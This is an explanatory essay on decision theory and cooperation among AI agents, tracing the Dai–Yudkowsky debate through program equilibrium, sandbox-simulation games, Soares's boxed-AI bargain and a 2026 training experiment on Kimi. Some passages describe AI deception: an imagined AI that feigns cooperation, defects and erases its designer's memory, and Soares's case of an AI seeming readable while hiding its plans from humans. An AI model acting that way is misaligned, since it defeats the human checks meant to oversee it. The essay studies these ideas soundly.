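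So Dai and Yudkowsky had the same rule but disagreed about how strongly strangers' decisions depend on each other. Yudkowsky thought Dai was already relying on dependence that he overlooked. When Dai argued that almost any designer would defect, he was guessing the output of code he had never seen. And if the first three meetings between alien AIs all ended in mutual cooperation, Dai would expect the same from the fourth. Yudkowsky called this a logical correlation, which people can find without studying source code.

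The example establishes less than Yudkowsky wanted. Three cases of mutual cooperation would give the agent good reason to expect cooperation from the next alien, but that expectation could raise c and d equally. If both are 0.9, the expected payoff is 5.5 for defecting and 4.5 for cooperating. Yudkowsky also needs the alien to reach its decision by the same line of reasoning as the agent, so that if the agent decides to defect, the alien does too. He believed that AI designers in general would reason alike, because they would all be working out the one smart thing to do.

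Dai answered that somebody was bound to reason differently. He imagined posing as a follower of Yudkowsky while building an AI that ran TDT but always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The AI would then alter his memory to remove the evidence, and beat every other AI. Yudkowsky accepted that a rare and unpredictable exception could succeed. But if many designers did this, TDT agents would expect it and start defecting even against one another.

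Dai then worked through the case in eleven steps and came closer to Yudkowsky's view. He reasoned that a TDT agent that can't identify other TDT agents should cooperate only if such agents are common enough, given the stakes. Evolution was unlikely to produce TDT, so TDT agents were probably rare among alien civilizations, and a TDT agent would probably defect against an alien AI. By this reasoning, a TDT agent could defect against the paperclip maximizer without a special rule, which Dai had thought impossible.

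Dai's remaining objection came from the April post. An agent that always defects has no reason to turn itself into a TDT agent unless it can prove that it has done so. Without proof, others treat it the same as before, and the change only makes it cooperate where it would have gained by defecting. Yudkowsky said that holding the other player's choice fixed assumes the answer, just like holding the contents of Omega's boxes fixed. But he agreed that a pure causal decision theorist would change its behavior only toward agents that see its code after the change. So Dai was right that agents that start out as causal decision theorists need some way of revealing their code in order to cooperate.

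### Smart losers and private rounds

Yudkowsky also told Dai to retract "smart losers", an earlier essay on why evolution hasn't made people more intelligent. The essay models a large population that pairs off at random each round to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection gives 0, while a lone defector gets 3 and the victim loses 10. Players cooperate with anyone in good standing and defect against anyone known to have betrayed such a player. Half of the results stay private, so a player who betrays a cooperator gains 1 point more than by cooperating, but has a one-half chance of becoming known for it and losing 2 points in every later round. That risk can be enough to deter betrayal.

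Now suppose that some smart players can predict which results will stay private, and that everyone knows who they are. The smart players defect whenever nobody will find out. An ordinary player who cooperates with one of them expects 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −4, so ordinary players may do better to treat all smart players as cheats from the start. The smart players are then worse off because of their intelligence, since they get 0 while ordinary players get 2 from one another.

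Yudkowsky replied that really smart players would foresee this and cooperate in private too, and that others would predict that, or at least see no reason to distrust them. Dai answered that most creatures in evolutionary history couldn't simulate a smart player, so their moves didn't depend on what it decided in private. He argued that a mutant that began to defect in private rounds would do better than its honest relatives, and honesty would disappear. Yudkowsky said that evolution and decision theory follow different dynamics. They do, but Dai's essay was about evolution, and Yudkowsky's argument for cooperating in private applies only where others can predict what a player does unobserved. Dai had made the same point about Jeffreyssai, whose public record couldn't show what he would do in private.

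### A game that TDT seems to lose

In a 19 August comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Dai gave an example in which he thought TDT clearly loses. Omega has built two TDT agents that can't modify themselves, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples. The player designs a third AI, whose code Omega's agents can read. Omega then picks two of the three at random for a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0, and neither knows which opponent it has.

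If the player submits a causal decision theorist, each TDT agent has an even chance of facing it or the other TDT agent. A TDT agent expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 from cooperating and only 1 from defecting, because the other TDT agent would reason the same way and defect too. Both TDT agents therefore cooperate. The causal decision theorist can only meet one of them, so it gets 6 by defecting, whereas a TDT entrant would have got 5. Even a player who accepts TDT should therefore submit a causal decision theorist.

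The entrant does so well partly because it never meets another of its kind. In a large population that is half TDT and half CDT, a CDT agent would average 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. If a fraction x of the population runs TDT and nobody can tell who does, TDT agents cooperate when 5x exceeds 1.

| Share running TDT | TDT agents | Average for TDT | Average for CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Cooperate | 3.75 | 4.75 |
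| 0.5 | Cooperate | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.25 | Cooperate | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | Defect | 1 | 1 |

While the TDT agents cooperate, causal decision theorists always score 1 point more than they do. Imitation would therefore make causal decision theorists more common, as it would deceivers whom nobody checks, until TDT agents made up less than a fifth of the population and everyone defected.

Yudkowsky called it an interesting dilemma but said it lay outside the class of problems TDT was meant for, because Omega's agents respond to how the entrant decides as well as to what it does. He also asked what would happen if Omega's agents defected whenever the player submitted a causal decision theorist. The entrant would then get 1 point, and the player would do better to submit a TDT agent and get 5. But carrying out the threat would leave Omega's agents with 1 point each instead of 2.5. Yudkowsky had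 no theory of which side gets to commit first and listed this as an open problem.

Dai suggested that if only one agent can simulate the other, the one that can't moves first in a logical sense, because the other must take its choice as given. This led to what he called "stupid winners", agents that profit from having too little computing power to respond to anyone. Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that TDT had this consequence. He said that a piece of cardboard with "defect" written on it can exploit TDT agents, but that this doesn't make the cardboard rational. If a player picks the cardboard because of how TDT agents will respond to it, those agents can take that reasoning into account. He conceded that the real issue was that his theory had no account of logical order.

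### Drescher, and the place of the April post

Dai also used the April argument against Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* (2006) tries to derive moral obligations partly from the reasoning that favors taking one box. Dai thought Drescher overlooked the difference between Newcomb's problem and the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and considered this a fatal flaw. Yudkowsky agreed that the incentives differ and that this might complicate the logic of the dilemma. But he suggested that deciding to spend effort looking for a way to defect could itself count as defection, or as defection with some probability.

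Yudkowsky's suggestion works between two agents who think alike. If one starts looking for a way to deceive the other, it can infer that the other is looking too, and it loses the mutual cooperation it hoped to exploit. Dai's paperclip maximizer has no such reason to avoid plotting unless its opponent's decision depends on whether it plots. For unlike agents, then, the suggestion requires the dependence that Dai had asked how to establish.

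The April post contributed that question, but the refusal to update came from elsewhere. Nesov had published counterfactual mugging on 19 March 2009, nearly three weeks before Dai's post, and Dai credited him with the solution as well as the problem. Drescher's book already contained a similar case, in which a player should give up $1,000 despite knowing that the large box is empty. Dai also said he reached the theory through the idea that all mathematical structures exist, and recalled posting something similar in 2001. In a comment on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he says that anthropic reasoning, which concerns what observers can infer from their own existence, originally led him to think in an updateless direction.

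Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT*, from 2012, includes the Prisoner's Dilemma along with Newcomb's problem, quantum immortality, the question of how to decide if all possible worlds exist, and Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about what to believe after waking without knowing which day it is. UDT solved the Prisoner's Dilemma only for agents whose computations are known to be related. One of the theory's proponents told the economist Robin Hanson on LessWrong that what UDT agents do in games with several players was still an open problem, and that a theory of how different agents are logically correlated was missing.

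## Attempts to answer the post's question, 2010 to 2026

The lack of a theory of logical correlation matters less if the players can read each other's code, because each can work out how the other will respond. Game theorists were studying this case before Dai's post, and later work extended it to programs that are not copies of each other.

### Programs that read each other's code

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed that two players can sustain cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if both submit a program that cooperates when the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0, each then gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who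 switched gets at most 2, so neither has a reason to switch.

The weakness of Tennenholtz's program is that it cooperates only if the other program matches it character for character. In Filan's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a February 2026 podcast interview, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that one extra space can turn cooperation into mutual defection. People who write their programs independently will hardly ever produce the same text, so the program is of little use to strangers.

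A looser test of the opponent's code can be fooled. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament, around 2014, in which many programs searched the opponent's code for particular words. He recalled that the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

Another idea is to run the opponent's program and copy its move, but two programs that do this call each other forever. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and three others, avoids this by having a program look for proofs about its opponent instead of running it. Their program FairBot cooperates if there is a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

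Two FairBots seem to face the same endless loop, since each has to prove something about what the other can prove. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, lets them avoid it. Arithmetic can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. But if it can prove "if X is provable, then X" for a particular statement X, then by Löb's theorem it can also prove X.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The notation □A means "A is provable".

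1. Each FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other does, so □A → B and □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each part, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
3. Putting these together, □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. Arithmetic can prove step 3, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "A and B".

Both programs therefore find their proofs and cooperate. The argument doesn't require them to have the same code, so they can even be written in different programming languages.

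Mutual defection would have been just as consistent. The programs avoid it only because each defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation. Oesterheld notes that if each program instead cooperated unless it found a proof of defection, the same reasoning would make both defect.

FairBot never cooperates with a defector, provided that arithmetic is sound. But it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which gets it 3 when defecting would have got it 5. Its only condition is that the opponent cooperates, which is also the condition in Yudkowsky's 2008 formula when read as plain logic. PrudentBot, a second program from Barasz and colleagues, comes closer to what he intended. It cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. The second proof needs the additional axiom that arithmetic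 is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators.

Real programs can't search for proofs forever, but in 2019 Andrew Critch showed that the result still holds if each program considers only proofs up to some sufficiently large length, which can differ between the two. Oesterheld's program needs no proofs. It cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its move. Two such programs call each other about 1/ε times on average before one cooperates unconditionally, and each earlier call then copies that move. If ε is below 1/3, a program that always defects against Oesterheld's averages 2 + 3ε, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Oesterheld's program also cooperates with programs that search for proofs, though they work very differently.

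Players can know that they will cooperate without being near-copies, but they must know that the code they are shown is the code that will run. The rules of a program game guarantee this without any effort from the players. Dai's post is about what it takes to get that guarantee, and Freeman's protocol was one demanding way to get it. Like that protocol, program games appeal to causal decision theorists, because a player's choice of program causes the opponent's response.

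Reading code doesn't guarantee a fair deal either. With payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0, one player could submit a program that cooperates 60 per cent of the time if the opponent always cooperates, and always defects otherwise. An opponent that always cooperates then gets 3 on average and the first player gets 5.4, while any other opponent gets at most 1. Dai worried in 2009 that an agent could use proof of its code for extortion. Oesterheld has "very mixed feelings" about theorems that allow so many outcomes.

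### Paying for a check

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) is the closest formal treatment of Dai's cost argument. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 and considers letting an AI from a company called Bobble invest it. If Bobble cooperates, the investment earns $50,000, which they split evenly. If Bobble defects, it takes the whole $150,000. Alice expects Bobble to defect, so she doesn't invest and neither gains anything.

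Now suppose that Alice can pay $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and learn what it will do. She can't simply do this every time. If she always checked, Bobble would always cooperate, so she could save the $7,000 by not checking, and then Bobble would do better to defect. In the equilibrium with checking, both sides randomize:

- Alice checks with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly. A defecting Bobble gets $150,000 one time in six, or $25,000 on average, which is the same as it gets by cooperating.
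- Bobble defects with probability 7/100. Trusting blindly then costs Alice an average of $7,000 in stolen savings, exactly the price of a check.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. The original equilibrium, in which she walks away, still exists as well.

A cheaper check makes Bobble more honest but doesn't lead Alice to check more often, because her probability of checking depends only on Bobble's incentive to defect. If a check costs c thousand dollars, Bobble defects with probability c/100, or 1 per cent of the time at $1,000. Alice's average gain is then 25(1 − c/100) − c = 25 − 1.25c thousand dollars. This falls to zero when a check costs $20,000, although cooperation is worth $25,000 to her. As in the earlier model with fixed shares of deceivers and conditional cooperators, a check stops being worthwhile before its price reaches the full gain from cooperation.

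Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both players better off whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is distrust of the player being simulated. It can also leave both worse off if that player needs privacy to cooperate.

The theorem doesn't extend to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the simulating player always makes the best reply to what the simulation reveals. Alice's best reply to a cooperative Bobble is to trust it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to a cooperator is to defect, so a player who ran the simulation would defect whatever it showed. The model therefore addresses trust when only one side is tempted to cheat, whereas both sides are tempted in Dai's problem.

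Even the one-sided result depends on how much the check reveals. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) lets the AI use random numbers that the simulator can't predict, so the check shows only how often the AI cooperates. Alice gains $20,000 if the AI, now supplied by a player called Bob, cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects. Once she has paid $2,000 for the check, she will trust any AI that cooperates more than five times in six, so Bob has no reason to supply one that cooperates more often than that. At five in six her average gain is zero, and she can't recover even a small fee. She therefore stops checking, and the players return to their original situation.

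Checking becomes useful again if Alice can trust Bob partially, which gives her less to gain and much less to lose than full trust. She then gives only partial trust to an AI that cooperates less than about 88 per cent of the time. Bob prefers full trust, so he mostly keeps to that rate, and Alice gains enough to outweigh a small loss from checking.

### A measure of similarity

In the 2026 interview, Oesterheld said that agents will usually not see each other's full source code and may not want to reveal their own. Humans can't reveal theirs at all. He thought institutions come closer to doing so, because outsiders can predict some of a country's decisions by reading its laws and constitution. He credited this idea to a paper by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell. Dai had asked for a method humans could use, and this is one of the few since 2009, though it works for governments and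 not for two strangers.

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each player sees only a single number measuring how similar the two players are. This is enough to support the same cooperative outcomes as seeing each other's full code, and simple machine-learning agents learned to cooperate using it.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) defines an equilibrium that fits Dai's question well. It depends on b, the probability that if one player changed strategy, the other would make the same change. At b = 0 this is the ordinary equilibrium of game theory, and at b = 1 the players are exact copies. For language models, exact copies must have the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt.

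Apply this to two players who are both cooperating. A player who switches to defection gets P with probability b and T otherwise, so cooperation is stable when

bP + (1 − b)T ≤ R, or b ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This gives a threshold of 2/3 for payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0, and 1/5 for payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0. Dai's updateless decision theory gave the same thresholds for c − d, the amount by which one player's cooperation raises the chance of the other's. The definition expresses the dependence between strangers as a number, but takes that number as an input, so the players still have to estimate it. A deceiver gains by making b look high, just as it gained by faking the biconditional.

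### Humans and a stronger AI

The AI researcher Nate Soares considered the case in which humans have to do the checking, in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). He was answering people who hoped that an AI with a theory like TDT or UDT would share the universe with humanity because it would be generally willing to cooperate. In one of his scenarios, humans have a paperclip maximizer locked in a box and offer to release it in exchange for half the universe.

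Let r be the probability that they release an AI that would keep the bargain, and r′ the probability that they release one that would break it. Keeping the bargain gives the AI half the universe with probability r, while breaking it gives the whole universe with probability r′. The AI should therefore keep the bargain only if r is more than twice r′.

Soares expects r and r′ to be almost equal. Humans who only partly understand the AI might give it a 50 per cent chance of keeping its word, decide that a quarter of the universe on average is better than the alternatives, and release it. By the same reasoning, they would release a traitor that looked just like it. An AI that would keep the bargain has good reason to make its mind easy to read, but Soares argues that it has an even stronger reason to seem readable while hiding its real plans in parts that humans don't understand. He adds that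 humans who could tell an honest AI from a traitor would understand minds well enough to build an AI that helped them without any bargain.

This is Dai's argument of April 2009 with much worse odds for the player who has to check. A commenter accepted it for large shares of the universe, but thought it failed for tiny ones, between a millionth and a trillionth. If the humans ask for a share s, the AI does better by keeping the bargain when r(1 − s) > r′, so for a very small s even a slight dependence is enough. Soares had discussed a single star system, about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe. He guessed that a superintelligence could study the humans closely enough to rule out even a dependence that small. He doesn't derive the 10⁻²⁴ figure, and nobody knows how to measure such a small dependence.

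The post's comments also reopened the argument about Dai's essay "smart losers", which concerns players who can predict which rounds will stay private. Yudkowsky called the original exchange 15 years old, which dates the new one to about 2024. Dai remarked that Yudkowsky had once held a view like the one Soares was criticizing. Yudkowsky doubted that he had ever called such agents friendly to each other, rather than good at coordinating with each other but not with humans. Dai clarified that Yudkowsky's 2009 comments implied that a human could cooperate with such an agent in a one-shot dilemma. By that reasoning, if alignment proved unsolvable, humanity should build an unaligned superintelligence and expect it to treat people well in return.

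Yudkowsky replied that by "dumb players" he had meant not humans but players who couldn't predict the private rounds and could otherwise simulate their opponents faithfully. He apologized for the possible misunderstanding. Dai pointed out that his essay mentions humans in its first paragraph, and quoted a 2009 comment in which Yudkowsky had discussed a game between Dai and a smart player. That comment supports Dai's reading. In it, Yudkowsky also gave a warning much like Soares's, that Dai would suffer if TDT agents worked out that he wasn't computing their decision correctly, because his decision would then not depend on theirs.

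Oliver Habryka objected to treating the creation of a superintelligence as a Prisoner's Dilemma because humanity can't make its choice depend on what the AI will do. An AI has no more reason to cooperate with such a player than with a program that always cooperates. Habryka thought that predicting a future AI well enough might be harder than aligning it. Dai answered that the standard dilemma was designed to prevent players from conditioning on each other's choices, and that Yudkowsky introduced the idea that they could do so by simulation or logical inference. Dai recalled that Yudkowsky was too optimistic about people's ability to make such predictions.

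Dai is right about the definition, but this makes little difference to the conclusion. Habryka expects no cooperation because humans can't establish the biconditional, which was also Dai's reason for hesitating in 2009.

### Copies in training

An August 2026 experiment, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, tested whether Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2.6 changes its views on decision theory after playing against copies of itself. Each prompt described a prisoner's dilemma against another instance with the same weights, reading the same text. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1.

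The researchers trained Kimi by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that score well. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and graded each one by its average payoff against the other 15. Each answer's reward was its grade minus the group's average grade.

| Answers in the group | Cooperator's grade | Defector's grade | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 cooperate | 1 | – | 1 |
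| 15 cooperate, 1 defects | 0.87 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 8 cooperate, 8 defect | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.5 |
| 16 defect | – | 0 | 0 |

In every mixed group, defectors score above the average and cooperators below it. A group earns more points if all its answers cooperate than if all defect, but subtracting the average gives every answer a reward of zero in both cases. The training therefore never rewards the gain from mutual cooperation. It compares each answer with the alternatives while holding the other 15 fixed, as a causal decision theorist would.

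After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory (CDT) as the correct theory when asked directly. On the 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory in the DTBench question set, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. When asked 20 times before training whether cooperating in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma is irrational, Kimi never answered yes. After training, it answered yes 18 times.

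The researchers say this shows that the effect is possible, in a very simplified setting they designed to make it easy to observe. They think developers are very unlikely to train models on games so close to the twin dilemma. More general multi-agent training might push models toward CDT much more weakly, but there could be far more of it. Other training might also easily cancel the effect. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

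The experiment doesn't address Dai's question about how to recognize a conditional cooperator among strangers, because the players are copies and the prompt tells them so. It does weaken Yudkowsky's 2009 expectation that AI designers would all arrive at the one smart thing to do. Kimi's answer on whether to cooperate with a twin changed with how its trainers calculated the reward, though they trained only a small set of added weights. Two agents can therefore share almost all their code and still give different answers.
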